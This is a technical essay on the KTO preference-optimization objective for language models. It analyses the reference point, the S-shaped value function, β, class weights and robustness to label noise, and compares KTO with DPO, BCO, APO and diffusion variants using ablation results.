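With 200 questions, a score of 53.5 has a standard error of √(0.535 × 0.465/200), or about 3.5 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 47 to 60. The standard error of the gap between two variants would be about 5 points if they answered different questions. They probably answered the same ones, which makes the standard error smaller. For example, if exactly one of the two variants was right on 50 of the 200 questions, it would be about 3.5 points. A single comparison therefore needs a gap of roughly 7 to 10 points before chance is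 an unlikely explanation.

The improvement from 39.0 to 53.5 is 29 questions and passes easily. A gap of 4 points is only 8 questions and could well be luck. Even a gap of 7 or 8 points is weak evidence when it is one of many comparisons. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-analyses models' scores on GSM8K questions and altered versions of them. Three Gemma models scored 7.0, 7.9 and 8.2 points lower on the altered versions. Each drop was significant at the usual 5% level on its own, but correcting for the number of tests raised the p-values to between 0.43 and 0.59. These margins also leave out any variation between training runs, which cannot be measured from a single score per variant.

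BBH scores don't fall on such a grid, and Ethayarajh and colleagues give no error margins for them. The scoring method may matter more for BBH. In the Tülu setup, the scorer takes the first word after "So the answer is", or the whole response if that phrase is missing. If the KTO ablations used the same scorer, a variant that stopped using the phrase would lose points even if its reasoning were just as good.

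## The reference point: what counts as a gain or a loss

KTO's gradient weights form a bell curve centred on z_0, so examples with implied rewards near z_0 get the most weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues set z_0 to the KL divergence, which is the average implied reward of the responses the policy might generate. They assume people judge a response against this average.

The two possible replies in the earlier example have implied rewards of 0.59 and −1.61 nats. Relative to the KL divergence of 0.37 nats, the first reply is a gain of 0.22 nats and the second a loss of 1.98 nats.

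### A bar that rises with the policy

The argument for this choice is that a policy can raise the reward of a desirable response by making the same change to all its answers. Suppose many desirable responses in a dataset begin with "Great question!", which opens 0.67% of the reference model's answers, and the policy learns to open 99% of its answers that way. The phrase alone gives each of these responses an implied reward of about 5 nats. But it also raises the KL divergence to about 4.9 nats, so the gain is only about 0.1 and the response's value is still about 0.5, as it was before training. To get a larger gain, the policy has to raise the probability of what is specific to the desirable responses.

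Ethayarajh and colleagues say that this reference point forces the model to learn exactly what makes an output desirable. That seems too strong, because they block the gradient through z_0, so training doesn't adjust any parameter to keep the KL divergence low. They also say that z_0 serves purely to control saturation. If the gradient did flow through z_0, undesirable examples would push the policy away from the reference model, because their value rises with z_0.

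Because no gradient flows through z_0, changing it only shifts the centre of the bell-shaped curve of gradient weights. Suppose a desirable and an undesirable response both open with the phrase and both have a log-ratio of 5 nats. With z_0 at 4.9, β at 0.1 and class weights of 1, each has a gradient weight of 0.025, almost exactly the maximum. Their gradients on the shared phrase have opposite signs and largely cancel, so the update mainly affects the parts where the responses differ. They would cancel just as well with z_0 at 0, where each weight would be 0.0235. The reference point matters much more when the policy has drifted a long way. If both log-ratios were 50 nats and z_0 were still 0, the weights would be only 0.0007.

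At the first step, the model has not drifted from the reference model, so every desirable example has a gradient weight of λ_D · β/4 and every undesirable one has a weight of λ_U · β/4. Training can't give more weight to easy or hard examples until their rewards differ.

The KL divergence is never negative, so neither is z_0, and whenever z_0 is above zero, a fall in a response's log-probability puts it further from the reference point than an equal rise. With z_0 at 5 nats, a response that has risen by 10 nats is 5 above the reference point and has a weight of 0.0235, while one that has fallen by 10 is 15 below and has a weight of 0.015. Saturation therefore comes sooner for relative losses. An undesirable response that has risen by 3 nats also counts as a relative loss, even though training has made it 20 times as likely.

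### Estimating z_0 from a microbatch

To avoid sampling from the policy, KTO reuses the responses in the microbatch, the group of examples that a processor handles at one time:

1. Shift the responses by one place, so that the first prompt gets the second response, the second prompt gets the third, and the last prompt gets the first.
2. For each mismatched pair, subtract the reference model's log-probability from the policy's.
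3. Average the results.
4. If the average is negative, replace it with zero.

With m examples and y_(m+1) standing for y_1, the estimate is

ẑ_0 = max(0, (1/m) · Σ log [π_θ(y_(i+1)|x_i) / π_ref(y_(i+1)|x_i)]), summed over i = 1, …, m.

(The formula in the KTO paper sums over m − 1 pairs but divides by m, which looks like an indexing slip.)

The size of a gain depends partly on which other examples are in the microbatch. In a microbatch of four, the mismatched pairs might have log-ratios of 3, 2, −2 and 1 nats. They average 1, so z_0 is 1, and a response with an implied reward of 3 nats is a gain of 2. In another microbatch, the log-ratios might be −3, 1, −2 and 0. They average −1, which the last step raises to 0, so the same response would be a gain of 3.

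Mismatching might put an explanation of inflation after a request for a soup recipe, and it requires an extra forward pass through the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues do it anyway because the matched responses are a poor sample of what the policy would write. Annotators or dataset builders have often chosen them as clearly good or clearly bad, and the model is trained directly on them, so their rewards are unusually high or low.

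The estimate is still biased. Replacing negative averages with zero reduces its variance but pushes it upwards. If the unclamped average were equally likely to be 1 or −1, its mean would be 0, but the clamped estimate would average 0.5. The estimate is also biased downwards, because the policy may learn to make undesirable responses less likely whatever the prompt.

A deeper problem is that the KL divergence is an average over responses the policy would write, and the policy would almost never write about inflation when someone asks for soup. The mismatched pairs mostly reflect changes that the policy makes regardless of the prompt, and they can miss even those. In the "Great question!" example, if every response in a microbatch lacked the phrase, the opening alone would contribute about −4.6 nats to each log-ratio. The estimate would then be 0, when the true divergence is 4.9.

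Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the bias on psychological grounds. They argue that people don't see the policy's full distribution either, and would probably use the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A rater would then give too much weight to outputs they had recently judged, whether or not those outputs suited the current prompt. The analogy is loose, because a microbatch need not contain anything that one rater saw recently, and the estimate depends on log-ratios that no rater sees.

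A microbatch needs at least two examples, because shifting the responses in a microbatch of one leaves the response paired with its own prompt. Hugging Face recommends at least four examples per step and warns that accumulating a large effective batch over several steps doesn't fix the poor estimates that small per-step batches give. If single log-ratios had a standard deviation of 4 nats, the average of four independent ones would have a standard error of 2 nats, and the average of 16 would have a standard error of 1. Errors in the estimate matter more when β is large. An error of 2 nats lowers the weight of an example at the true centre by about 1% when β is 0.1 and by about 21% when β is 0.5.

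Papers differ in how many examples share a reference point. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (August 2026) defines a separate one for each prompt. *ToolRec* (2026), which recommends queries to users of on-device assistants, defines it as an average over the whole dataset. Jung and colleagues describe a version that pairs each prompt with the responses to all the other prompts in the batch, so a batch of four gives 12 mismatched pairs instead of four.

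Using a shared reference point could matter when the policy has drifted further on some prompts than on others. If the KL divergence is 20 nats on coding prompts and close to zero on recipe prompts, a typical coding answer counts as a gain and a typical recipe as a loss relative to a shared reference point of 10.

If engineers have already fine-tuned the reference model on the same responses that KTO will use as desirable examples, the estimate of z_0 soon approaches zero. The policy has already learned the desirable responses, and it tends to spread the probability it removes from undesirable responses across many others. In this case Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting z_0 to 0 to save computation. They consider the estimate necessary when the model had no earlier fine-tuning or was fine-tuned on other data.

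### Training without a reference point

The ablation experiments included a version of KTO without the reference point, z_0. The starting model had been fine-tuned on different data from KTO's, and the advice in such cases is to estimate z_0.

| Test | Before | Standard KTO | KTO without z_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2 | 58.6 | 58.5 |
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
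| BBH | 46.3 | 52.6 | 49.0 |

Removing z_0 lowered all four test scores, by 4.0 points on GSM8K, 3.6 on BBH and almost nothing on the other two. The drop on GSM8K could easily be chance. Without z_0, KTO still gained 10.5 points on GSM8K, compared with 14.5 for standard KTO, and 2.7 on BBH, compared with 6.3. These results are weak evidence that the reference point helps, and stronger evidence that most of the improvement in mathematics came from something else.

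### The midpoint between good and bad

DPO uses the dispreferred response's reward as the reference point for the preferred response. Unlike in KTO, gradients flow through this reference point, so lowering the dispreferred response's reward reduces the training loss as much as raising the preferred response's reward by the same amount.

Jung and colleagues proposed Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), which uses single labels and puts the reference point halfway between the two classes. It treats training as a classification problem, in which desirable responses should score above a threshold δ and undesirable ones below it. If a is β times the implied reward of a desirable response, and b is β times that of an undesirable one, the training losses are −log σ(a − δ) and −log σ(δ − b).

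Jung and colleagues prove that the sum of these two is always greater than DPO's training loss for the same responses, and they choose δ to make the excess small. Since −log σ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), the sum is

log[(1 + e^(δ−a)) · (1 + e^(b−δ))] = log[1 + e^(b−a) + e^(δ−a) + e^(b−δ)].

DPO's training loss is log[1 + e^(b−a)], so the excess comes from the last two terms, e^(δ−a) + e^(b−δ). Raising δ makes the first of these larger and the second smaller. Their sum is lowest where its derivative is zero:

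e^(δ−a) − e^(b−δ) = 0, so δ − a = b − δ, and δ = (a + b)/2.

(The proof in the 2024 paper has a plus sign where this derivative needs a minus, but it reaches the right answer.)

For example, suppose the desirable response is at 30 nats, the undesirable one is at 10, and β = 0.1, so a = 3 and b = 1. The two extra terms add up to 2.77 when δ = 0 and to 0.74 when δ = 2, the midpoint of a and b.

Setting δ to the midpoint also makes training push the desirable response up as hard as it pushes the undesirable one down. BCO's gradient weight is β · σ(δ − a) for the desirable response and β · σ(b − δ) for the undesirable one. At the midpoint, both weights are 0.027. With δ at 0, they are 0.005 and 0.073, so training would push the undesirable response down about 15 times as hard as it pushed the desirable one up.

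Unpaired data has no single a and b, so Jung and colleagues average the rewards of each class, take the midpoint of the two averages and smooth it with a moving average. The result approximates the best δ, because the derivation gives the best δ for one pair at a time.

Unlike KTO's z_0, the midpoint can be negative. If training has lowered the log-probability of desirable responses by 10 nats and of undesirable ones by 40, the midpoint is −25 and the desirable response counts as a gain. Under KTO, both responses are losses relative to z_0. A gain in BCO, as in DPO, is therefore relative to other responses, while in KTO a response has to become more likely than it was before training to count as a gain.

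To test the shift on its own, Jung and colleagues trained StableLM-2 1.6B and Mistral 7B with and without it on two preference datasets. GPT-4 preferred the version trained with the shift for both models on both datasets. The effect was smaller in a simulation of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, where the shift raised StableLM's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 12.2% to 13.8%. Reweighting the thumbs-down examples so that their prompts resembled the thumbs-up prompts raised it to 14.8% without the shift and 16.2% with it.

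Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, trained models to write like a particular user, with that user's texts as desirable examples and other people's as undesirable ones. They warn that BCO's reference point drifts towards the larger class. This happens if the trainer pools all the rewards. With 5 desirable responses at 30 nats and 15 undesirable ones at 10, the pooled average is 15, while the midpoint between the two class averages is 20. Jung and colleagues' formula averages each class first, so it shouldn't have this problem as written, although a small batch may contain few examples of the rarer class.

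Ma and colleagues keep a separate moving average for each class and use the midpoint of the averages as the reference point. They tested this on the 40 users with the longest histories. Without the separate averages, performance fell noticeably when the classes were unequal in size. When the user's history was short and the training data had 1.5 times as many texts from other people as from the user, the model did worse than one trained only on the user's texts. This gap shrank as the history grew.

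### The batch mean in ELBO-KTO

The clearest evidence that a reference point helps comes from diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked response and fill in the words over several rounds, not necessarily from left to right. Calculating the exact probability of a finished response is impractical for these models, so KTO's implied reward isn't available.

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ELBO-KTO, which replaces the log-probability with the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds it. The method estimates the ELBO by hiding a random selection of the response's tokens, measuring how well the model predicts them, and averaging over several such selections. The implied reward is the policy's estimate minus the reference model's.

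Estimating the KL divergence this way would have taken too much computation, so Jindal and colleagues used the average implied reward of the training batch as the reference point. This average is taken over matched responses, which Ethayarajh and colleagues avoided as unrepresentative. When a batch has equal numbers of good and bad examples, however, the average is exactly midway between the mean rewards of the two classes. As in KTO, no gradient flows through the reference point, and it needs no extra computation.

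They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, with and without this baseline at three settings. GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model.

| β | Learning rate | Win rate without baseline | Win rate with batch mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.6% | 65.9% | 5.3 points |
| 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.4% | 64.7% | 7.3 points |
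| 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.5% | 64.8% | 9.3 points |

The 90% interval for the best result is 63.7% to 68.0%, so even the smallest of these differences is hard to attribute to the choice of test prompts. The pattern also fits the idea that the baseline prevents saturation. The baseline helped more with a larger β, which narrows the bell, and with a higher learning rate, which probably moves the policy further from zero. With the baseline, the win rate hardly depended on the settings. But three settings is a small sample, and the method has a source of noise that ordinary KTO lacks.

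That noise comes from the random masking, which makes every reward an estimate. Jindal and colleagues prove that no baseline shared by the whole batch leaves less masking noise in the centred rewards than the batch mean. Subtracting the mean removes the noise that the rewards have in common. But the batch mean plus any constant, such as 10 nats, removes just as much, so the proof doesn't establish where the centre should be. An ordinary language model gives exact log-probabilities, so it has no masking noise to remove, and only the argument about saturation still applies.

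### Fixing the reference point at zero

APO-Zero keeps the reference point at zero throughout training. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) defined it for preference pairs in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, with the loss −σ(β · r(x, y_w)) + σ(β · r(x, y_l)). Apart from a constant, this is the KTO loss with equal class weights and z_0 fixed at zero, where the two responses in each pair are treated as separate examples. Hugging Face offers an unpaired version, which doesn't use the mismatched prompt-response pairs that KTO uses to estimate z_0.

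D'Oosterlinck and colleagues provide a second test of removing z_0. They compared APO-Zero with a paired form of KTO that kept the KL reference point. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts, for 18 passes each. After every pass, they tested it on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the average change in score over the 18 tests.

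| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | June 2024 version: KTO | June: APO-Zero | August 2024 version: KTO | August: APO-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two from other models | The other one | −2.9 | −2.0 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Better of two from Llama | The other one | −0.5 | 0.0 | +1.1 | +2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | +0.8 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +4.4 |
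| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | −5.2 | −2.7 | +0.5 | −12.0 |

A reference point of zero did better in seven of the eight comparisons, the opposite of what Ethayarajh and colleagues found. Several of the differences are small compared with the variation between passes, which typically had a standard deviation of 1 to 2 points. KTO did much better in the remaining comparison, on GPT-4 Turbo's own answers, where it gained half a point on the August questions and APO-Zero lost 12. Together, the two experiments don't show that estimating the KL divergence is better than using zero for ordinary language models.

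### Psychological standard or centring device

In the disease problem, moving the reference point from 600 deaths to none reversed what most people chose. In KTO, by contrast, the label fixes the direction of each update in advance, so moving z_0 changes only its strength. No one in this work has asked raters what they expected before they read a response, which would be the obvious way to find their reference points.

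A theoretical result supports the same conclusion. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that with equal weights, the lowest possible KTO training loss, summed over the two classes, is 1 minus the total variation distance between the distributions of desirable and undesirable responses. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Adding the same amount to z_0 and to every implied reward leaves the loss unchanged, so in this idealised setting z_0 can affect how training proceeds but not the lowest loss it could reach. The result assumes that training can choose rewards freely, whereas a real policy's probabilities must add up to one, so it can't make every response more likely.

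The KL divergence, the midpoint and the batch mean are therefore best understood as ways to keep examples off the flat parts of the curve, or to balance the two classes. Only KTO's reference point has a psychological justification, and the estimate used in practice does not closely match it.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that whether a response is desirable depends on how good the model already is, which is closer to a human standard of comparison. An answer worth 8 out of 10 is a gain for a model that usually scores 6 and a loss for one that usually scores 9. About 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so training Llama to make them more likely could make it worse. KTO's z_0 doesn't prevent this, because it measures how far probabilities have moved, not response quality.

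APO-Down is designed for such data. It lowers the probability of both responses, and lowers that of the dispreferred one more. Here the reference point does change the direction of training, since training makes even the "preferred" response less likely. Training on the answers from other models, most of them weaker, raised Llama's average score on the June questions by 0.6 points with APO-Down, but lowered it by 2.0 with APO-Zero and by 2.9 with KTO. On GPT-4 Turbo's revisions, which were generally better than Llama's own answers, APO-Down lowered the score by 5.2 points and APO-Zero raised it by 2.9.

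## Diminishing sensitivity: the S-shaped curve and β

KTO's gradient weight is largest at the reference point and falls to half its maximum at a distance of 1.76/β nats, which is 17.6 nats when β is 0.1 and 3.5 nats when β is 0.5. Further out, it declines exponentially, so when β is 0.1, every additional 23 nats cuts it by about a factor of 10.

The table compares this curve with two others at β = 0.1, giving each weight as a percentage of its curve's maximum. "The wrong way" means that a desirable response is below the reference point or an undesirable one is above it. In DPO, it means that the dispreferred response has the higher implicit reward.

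| Position of the example | KTO | DPO | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nats the wrong way | 3% | 99% | 100% |
| 20 nats the wrong way | 42% | 88% | 100% |
| At the reference point | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 20 nats the right way | 42% | 12% | 100% |
| 50 nats the right way | 3% | 1% | 100% |

KTO and DPO both give little weight to examples that the policy has already learned. KTO also gives little weight to the policy's worst mistakes, whereas DPO gives them the most. With a linear value function, an example's weight would stay the same however well or badly the policy handled it. The reference point would then be irrelevant, because moving it would not change any weights.

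### Mislabelled examples and hard ones

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO's update shrinks to zero as an example's implied reward goes to plus or minus infinity, because one of the two factors in σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), where u = β(r − z_0), goes to zero at each end. KTO therefore learns almost nothing from examples that look far too easy or far too hard. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this may be "a blessing in disguise", because human feedback is noisy and a desirable example with a very negative reward may have the wrong label.

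An example is "hard" here if training on other examples has moved it far to the wrong side of the reference point. Every example starts with full weight, however improbable its response is. Suppose a rater mistakenly marks a rude reply as desirable in a dataset where most rude replies are marked undesirable. At first, the wrong label has as much influence as any other. As the policy learns to avoid rudeness, the reply's implied reward drops. With β = 0.1, its weight is 7% of the peak once the implied reward is 40 nats below the reference point.

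The difference from DPO can be large late in training. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, and training has moved every correctly labelled example 40 nats toward its label and every mislabelled one 40 nats away from its label. In DPO, one mislabelled pair then has as much weight as 55 correct ones, so the mislabelled pairs account for about 74% of the total weight. In KTO, all the examples have the same small weight, so the mislabelled ones account for only 5% of the total.

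The drawback is that KTO also gives little weight to correct but unusual examples. If most desirable responses in a dataset are long, training may make a good one-word answer much less likely, and the label that should correct this will then have little effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO could therefore underfit complicated data, and they suggest lowering β and training for more epochs (passes through the data). With β = 0.02, an example 40 nats the wrong way keeps 86% of the peak weight instead of 7%. But lowering β also restores the influence of mislabelled examples, because the objective doesn't distinguish them from correct but unusual ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better than KTO when the feedback has little noise and few contradictions.

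### Tests with wrong labels

KTO may also tolerate wrong labels for a reason that has nothing to do with saturation. With both class weights at 1, a response's training loss is 1 − σ(u) if its label is "desirable" and σ(u) if it is "undesirable", so the two always add up to 1. Suppose a random fraction ε of the labels is wrong. An example whose training loss would be ℓ under the correct label then has an expected training loss of

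(1 − ε)ℓ + ε(1 − ℓ) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ + ε.

With 30% of labels wrong, this is 0.4ℓ + 0.3. The noise shrinks and shifts the training loss, but the same policy minimises it with or without the noise, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. DPO lacks this property. Its training losses for the two labels add up to 1.39 when neither response leads and to 5.01 when one leads by 50 nats (with β = 0.1), so random errors penalise a policy for being confident.

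Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove a result of this kind for preference pairs. Their result also covers errors that are more common in one direction, because swapping the two responses in a pair swaps the label. Single labels have no equivalent swap, so uneven errors unintentionally change the class weights. If 20% of the good responses are labeled "bad" and 10% of the bad ones are labeled "good", the formula multiplies the training loss by 0.6 for good responses and by 0.8 for bad ones.

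Nishimori and colleagues first tested the idea on pairs of handwritten digits. They randomly flipped some labels, then trained a small network to pick the larger digit. The table shows accuracy on new pairs.

| Training loss | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in DPO | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| S-shaped, as in KTO | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Straight line | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |

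The straight line's two training losses also add up to a constant. It lost the fewest points to the flips, though it started far behind. This suggests that the resistance to noise comes mainly from the constant sum, which doesn't require saturation. The bend in the curve seems to matter more for how well the network learns in the first place.

They then trained Llama 3.2 3B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. As the share of flipped pairs rose from zero to 40%, DPO's win rate against the reference answers fell from 60.3% to 55.5%, while the S-shaped version's fell from 63.3% to 60.7%. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, DPO's win rate fell from 84.5% to 79.6% and the S-shaped version's from 85.8% to 82.1%. This is good evidence for the curve but less direct evidence for KTO, because they applied the curve to the difference between two responses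 and used no KL reference point.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested KTO itself in a study of privacy, *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment*. They falsified some labels so that nobody could reconstruct a rater's exact preferences. The standard method flips every label with the same probability, which is 27% at a privacy budget of 2 (a lower budget means more privacy and more flips). Their method uses the rater's ranking of the responses to concentrate the flips on borderline cases. KTO gave better average results with their method than with the standard one at every privacy budget they tried, for both Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B.

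The result suggests that saturation doesn't filter out obvious errors well. If it did, flips on the clearly best and worst responses should have done little harm, because correct training would move those examples furthest from their false labels. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two methods offered equal privacy but not necessarily equal numbers of flips, and no DPO model was trained on the same flipped labels. Still, it shows that KTO is vulnerable to bad labels.

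*SeaPO* (2025) includes a small direct comparison of KTO and DPO. The "bad" response in each pair was picked at random from the remaining candidates, so it was sometimes correct. KTO improved the model modestly on this data, while DPO's results were inconsistent.

Systematic label errors are harder to resist than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels according to length, so that shorter responses seemed better, and its pairwise method, GAPO, outperformed objectives designed for noisy labels. KTO's curve would probably offer little protection against such errors. If enough labels favor short responses, the policy learns to produce them, and the mislabelled examples end up on the side of the reference point that matches their labels.

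### Changing the shape of the curve

The KTO ablations replaced the S-shaped curve with either log σ, which is concave everywhere and is used in DPO and BCO, or a straight line.

| Test | Before | S-shaped (standard KTO) | Concave | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2 | 58.6 | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 53.5 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.6 | 28.8 |
| BBH | 46.3 | 52.6 | 43.2 | 6.1 |
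| TyDi QA | 36.3 | 31.2 | 36.6 | 33.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 6.4 | 12.5 | 7.4 | 10.3 |

Replacing KTO's S-shaped curve with a concave one lowered its score by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH, but raised it by 5.4 on TyDi QA. The GSM8K drop is about 22 questions out of 200, which is hard to attribute to chance. The concave version's six scores are all within 2.5 points of DPO's in the same experiment, even though it learned from single labels and used KTO's reference point. At least in this setting, KTO's results seem to have differed from DPO's because its curve flattens for relative losses.

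The straight line's score of 6.1 on BBH is a collapse. A straight line pushes down every undesirable response with constant force, however improbable that response already is. A log-probability of −139 nats can rise by at most 139 nats, which would make the response certain, but it can fall without limit. With β = 0.1, making a desirable response certain from that starting point would lower the training loss by 13.9, while pushing an undesirable one down to −1,000 nats would lower it by 86. The easiest way to keep reducing the training loss is therefore to make undesirable responses ever more improbable. Good and bad answers to the same prompt share much of their vocabulary, grammar and format, so this can damage the good answers too.

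The straight-line model still scored 3 points higher on GSM8K than the model before training, and also improved on AlpacaEval 2, so it hadn't lost its general ability to reason or write. It may have done badly on BBH because it stopped giving answers in the expected form, but Ethayarajh and colleagues report only the scores.

Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted KTO to the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-5. They trained it on about 238,000 desirable and 691,000 undesirable images, and tried concave, convex and S-shaped curves. On 3,500 prompts, the S-shaped curve had the highest average score from PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer.

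Li and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with points on a plane instead of images, to make the differences easier to see. The desirable and undesirable points formed two nearby clusters. The concave curve pushed the model away from the undesirable cluster so strongly that it overshot the desirable one. The convex curve, which pushes hardest on examples that are already going well, kept the model close to the desirable points but included some undesirable ones. The S-shaped curve balanced these two effects. Li and colleagues argue that it should also handle noisy preferences better, though they didn't test this by flipping labels, and they regard the best choice of curve as an open question.

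A later result for image models goes against early saturation. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, argue that DPO's weights shrink too soon for image training, which needs many small corrections to fine visual detail. Their method lowers a pair's weight linearly as the pair improves, down to a small positive minimum. Because the weight is linear, the value function is curved, unlike the linear one in the KTO ablations. The method beat earlier versions of DPO on three image models. But it also updated the reference model during training, and it changed the weighting only for pairs, so it doesn't directly contradict the results for KTO's S shape.

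*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) uses another shape for text. Its training loss for a pair becomes exactly zero once the preferred response leads by a set margin, while badly misordered pairs still produce a nearly constant gradient. SLIME outperformed DPO and SimPO, but it also has two other terms that protect the probabilities of both responses, so these comparisons provide little evidence about the effect of the curve.

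### Risk aversion or a limit on drift

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe β as a measure of risk aversion, which is accurate as a description of the curve. Economists often measure risk aversion by −v″/v′, the curvature of the value function relative to its slope. For KTO this is β(2σ(u) − 1), which is zero at the reference point and approaches β for large gains and −β for large relative losses. On Tversky and Kahneman's median curve, the same measure is 0.12/x for a gain x, so it shrinks as the gain grows.

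The curvature affects how training distributes its successes and failures across responses. With β = 0.1, two desirable responses that are both 10 nats above the reference point have a total value of 1.46, compared with 1.38 if one is 20 nats above and the other is level with it. KTO therefore favours spreading gains evenly. Below the reference point, two responses at −10 nats have a total value of 0.54, compared with 0.62 for one at −20 and one at zero, so KTO favours letting one response fall further if that brings the other up to the reference point.

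DPO's β, which comes from RLHF's penalty for drift, can set a target for the margin between two responses. If 73% of raters prefer one response to another, DPO's updates on that pair balance out at a log-ratio margin of 10 nats when β is 0.1 and 2 nats when β is 0.5. KTO's β sets no such target, because at any β, raising a desirable response's reward further above a given reference point always increases the response's value, though by less and less.

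Hugging Face describes KTO's β as controlling deviation from the reference model, while *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* describes it as the sensitivity of the value function. The gradient supports the second description, because it contains only the bell-shaped weight and no term that pulls the policy back toward the reference model. A larger β tends to limit drift in practice, but only because examples reach the flat part of the curve sooner and stop changing the policy.

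The two objectives also respond differently to β when labels are wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, notes that a large β makes DPO's updates more sensitive to noisy labels. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 increases DPO's weight on a pair 10 nats in the wrong direction from 73% of its maximum to 99%, but reduces KTO's weight on an example the same distance in the wrong direction from 79% of its maximum to 3%.

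An experiment with only desirable examples fits this reading. When β is very small, the curve is almost straight over the range that matters, so every desirable response has nearly the same weight, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a model with KTO on desirable responses alone and compared it with supervised fine-tuning on the same data. With β = 0.01, five of the six test scores were within about 1 point of the supervised model's, including GSM8K, where the KTO model scored 1.5 and the supervised model 1.0. With β = 0.1, the KTO model's GSM8K score rose to 12.5 and its BBH score fell from 33.2 to 29.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the similarity at low β to a weaker constraint to stay close to the reference model, but the flatter weights explain it more directly.

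### Choosing β and the learning rate

The ablations tried three values of β with both kinds of example.

| β | Distance to half the peak weight | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 176 nats | 57.3 | 54.0 | 33.2 | 49.8 |
| 0.1 | 17.6 nats | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 nats | 58.3 | 45.0 | 32.7 | 51.8 |

No value of β was best on every test. The largest difference was an 8.5-point drop on GSM8K at β = 0.5, which is consistent with underfitting but amounts to only 17 questions. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01, which widens the bell tenfold, made little difference.

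That last result also helps explain the straight line's collapse. With β = 0.01, an example 50 nats from the reference point still has 94% of the peak weight, so the curve is close to a straight line for moderate changes. Yet this version scored 49.8 on BBH, while the straight line scored 6.1. The most natural explanation is that training with the straight line lowered the log-probability of some responses by hundreds of nats, far enough that their weight would have fallen close to zero even with β = 0.01.

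Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a β between 0.01 and 0.10 for larger models that have already had supervised fine-tuning, and between 0.10 and 1.00 for smaller models that go straight to KTO. Their preferred settings for Llama-3 8B are 0.05 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.10 without it. For Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, they are 0.10 and 0.50. They don't explain the pattern. Based on saturation alone, one might expect the opposite pattern, since a model without earlier fine-tuning presumably has further to move and would benefit from the wider bell that a smaller β gives.

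The best settings for Qwen also depend on the test. The model trained directly with β = 0.50 scored 16.6 on a length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval, while the model given supervised fine-tuning first and then trained with β = 0.10 scored 13.0. On BBH, the first model scored 20.4 and the second scored 32.4. The models differ in both β and earlier training, so it isn't clear which caused the differences in score.

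Ethayarajh and colleagues found that results depended more on the learning rate than on any other setting. They say KTO usually needs 2 to 10 times DPO's learning rate because its rewards, measured from the reference point, tend to be much smaller. All four of their recommended settings use a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, with β ranging from 0.05 to 0.50. Hugging Face is more cautious. It usually caps the rate at 10⁻⁶ for β = 0.1 and advises lower rates when β is smaller. It also recommends staying between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ in every case, and adding epochs if a small dataset needs more training.

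A smaller β makes every gradient smaller, but AdamW cancels most of that effect, just as it does when both class weights change together. A smaller β also widens the bell, so examples keep contributing to the gradient for longer and the policy can drift further before they saturate. Lowering the learning rate along with β would compensate for this, although Hugging Face doesn't give a reason for its rule. At β = 0.1 the two recommendations differ by a factor of five, and since the learning rate matters so much, it makes sense to try both 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ before adjusting β.

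## Loss aversion: the weights λ_D and λ_U

KTO's remaining settings are the class weights λ_D and λ_U, which replace Tversky and Kahneman's λ. They work differently from λ, and when both are at their default value of 1, they add no loss aversion.

### A weight that follows the label

In the 1992 formula, λ puts a kink in the curve at the reference point. If α is 1, for example, the slope is 1 just above the reference point and 2.25 just below it.

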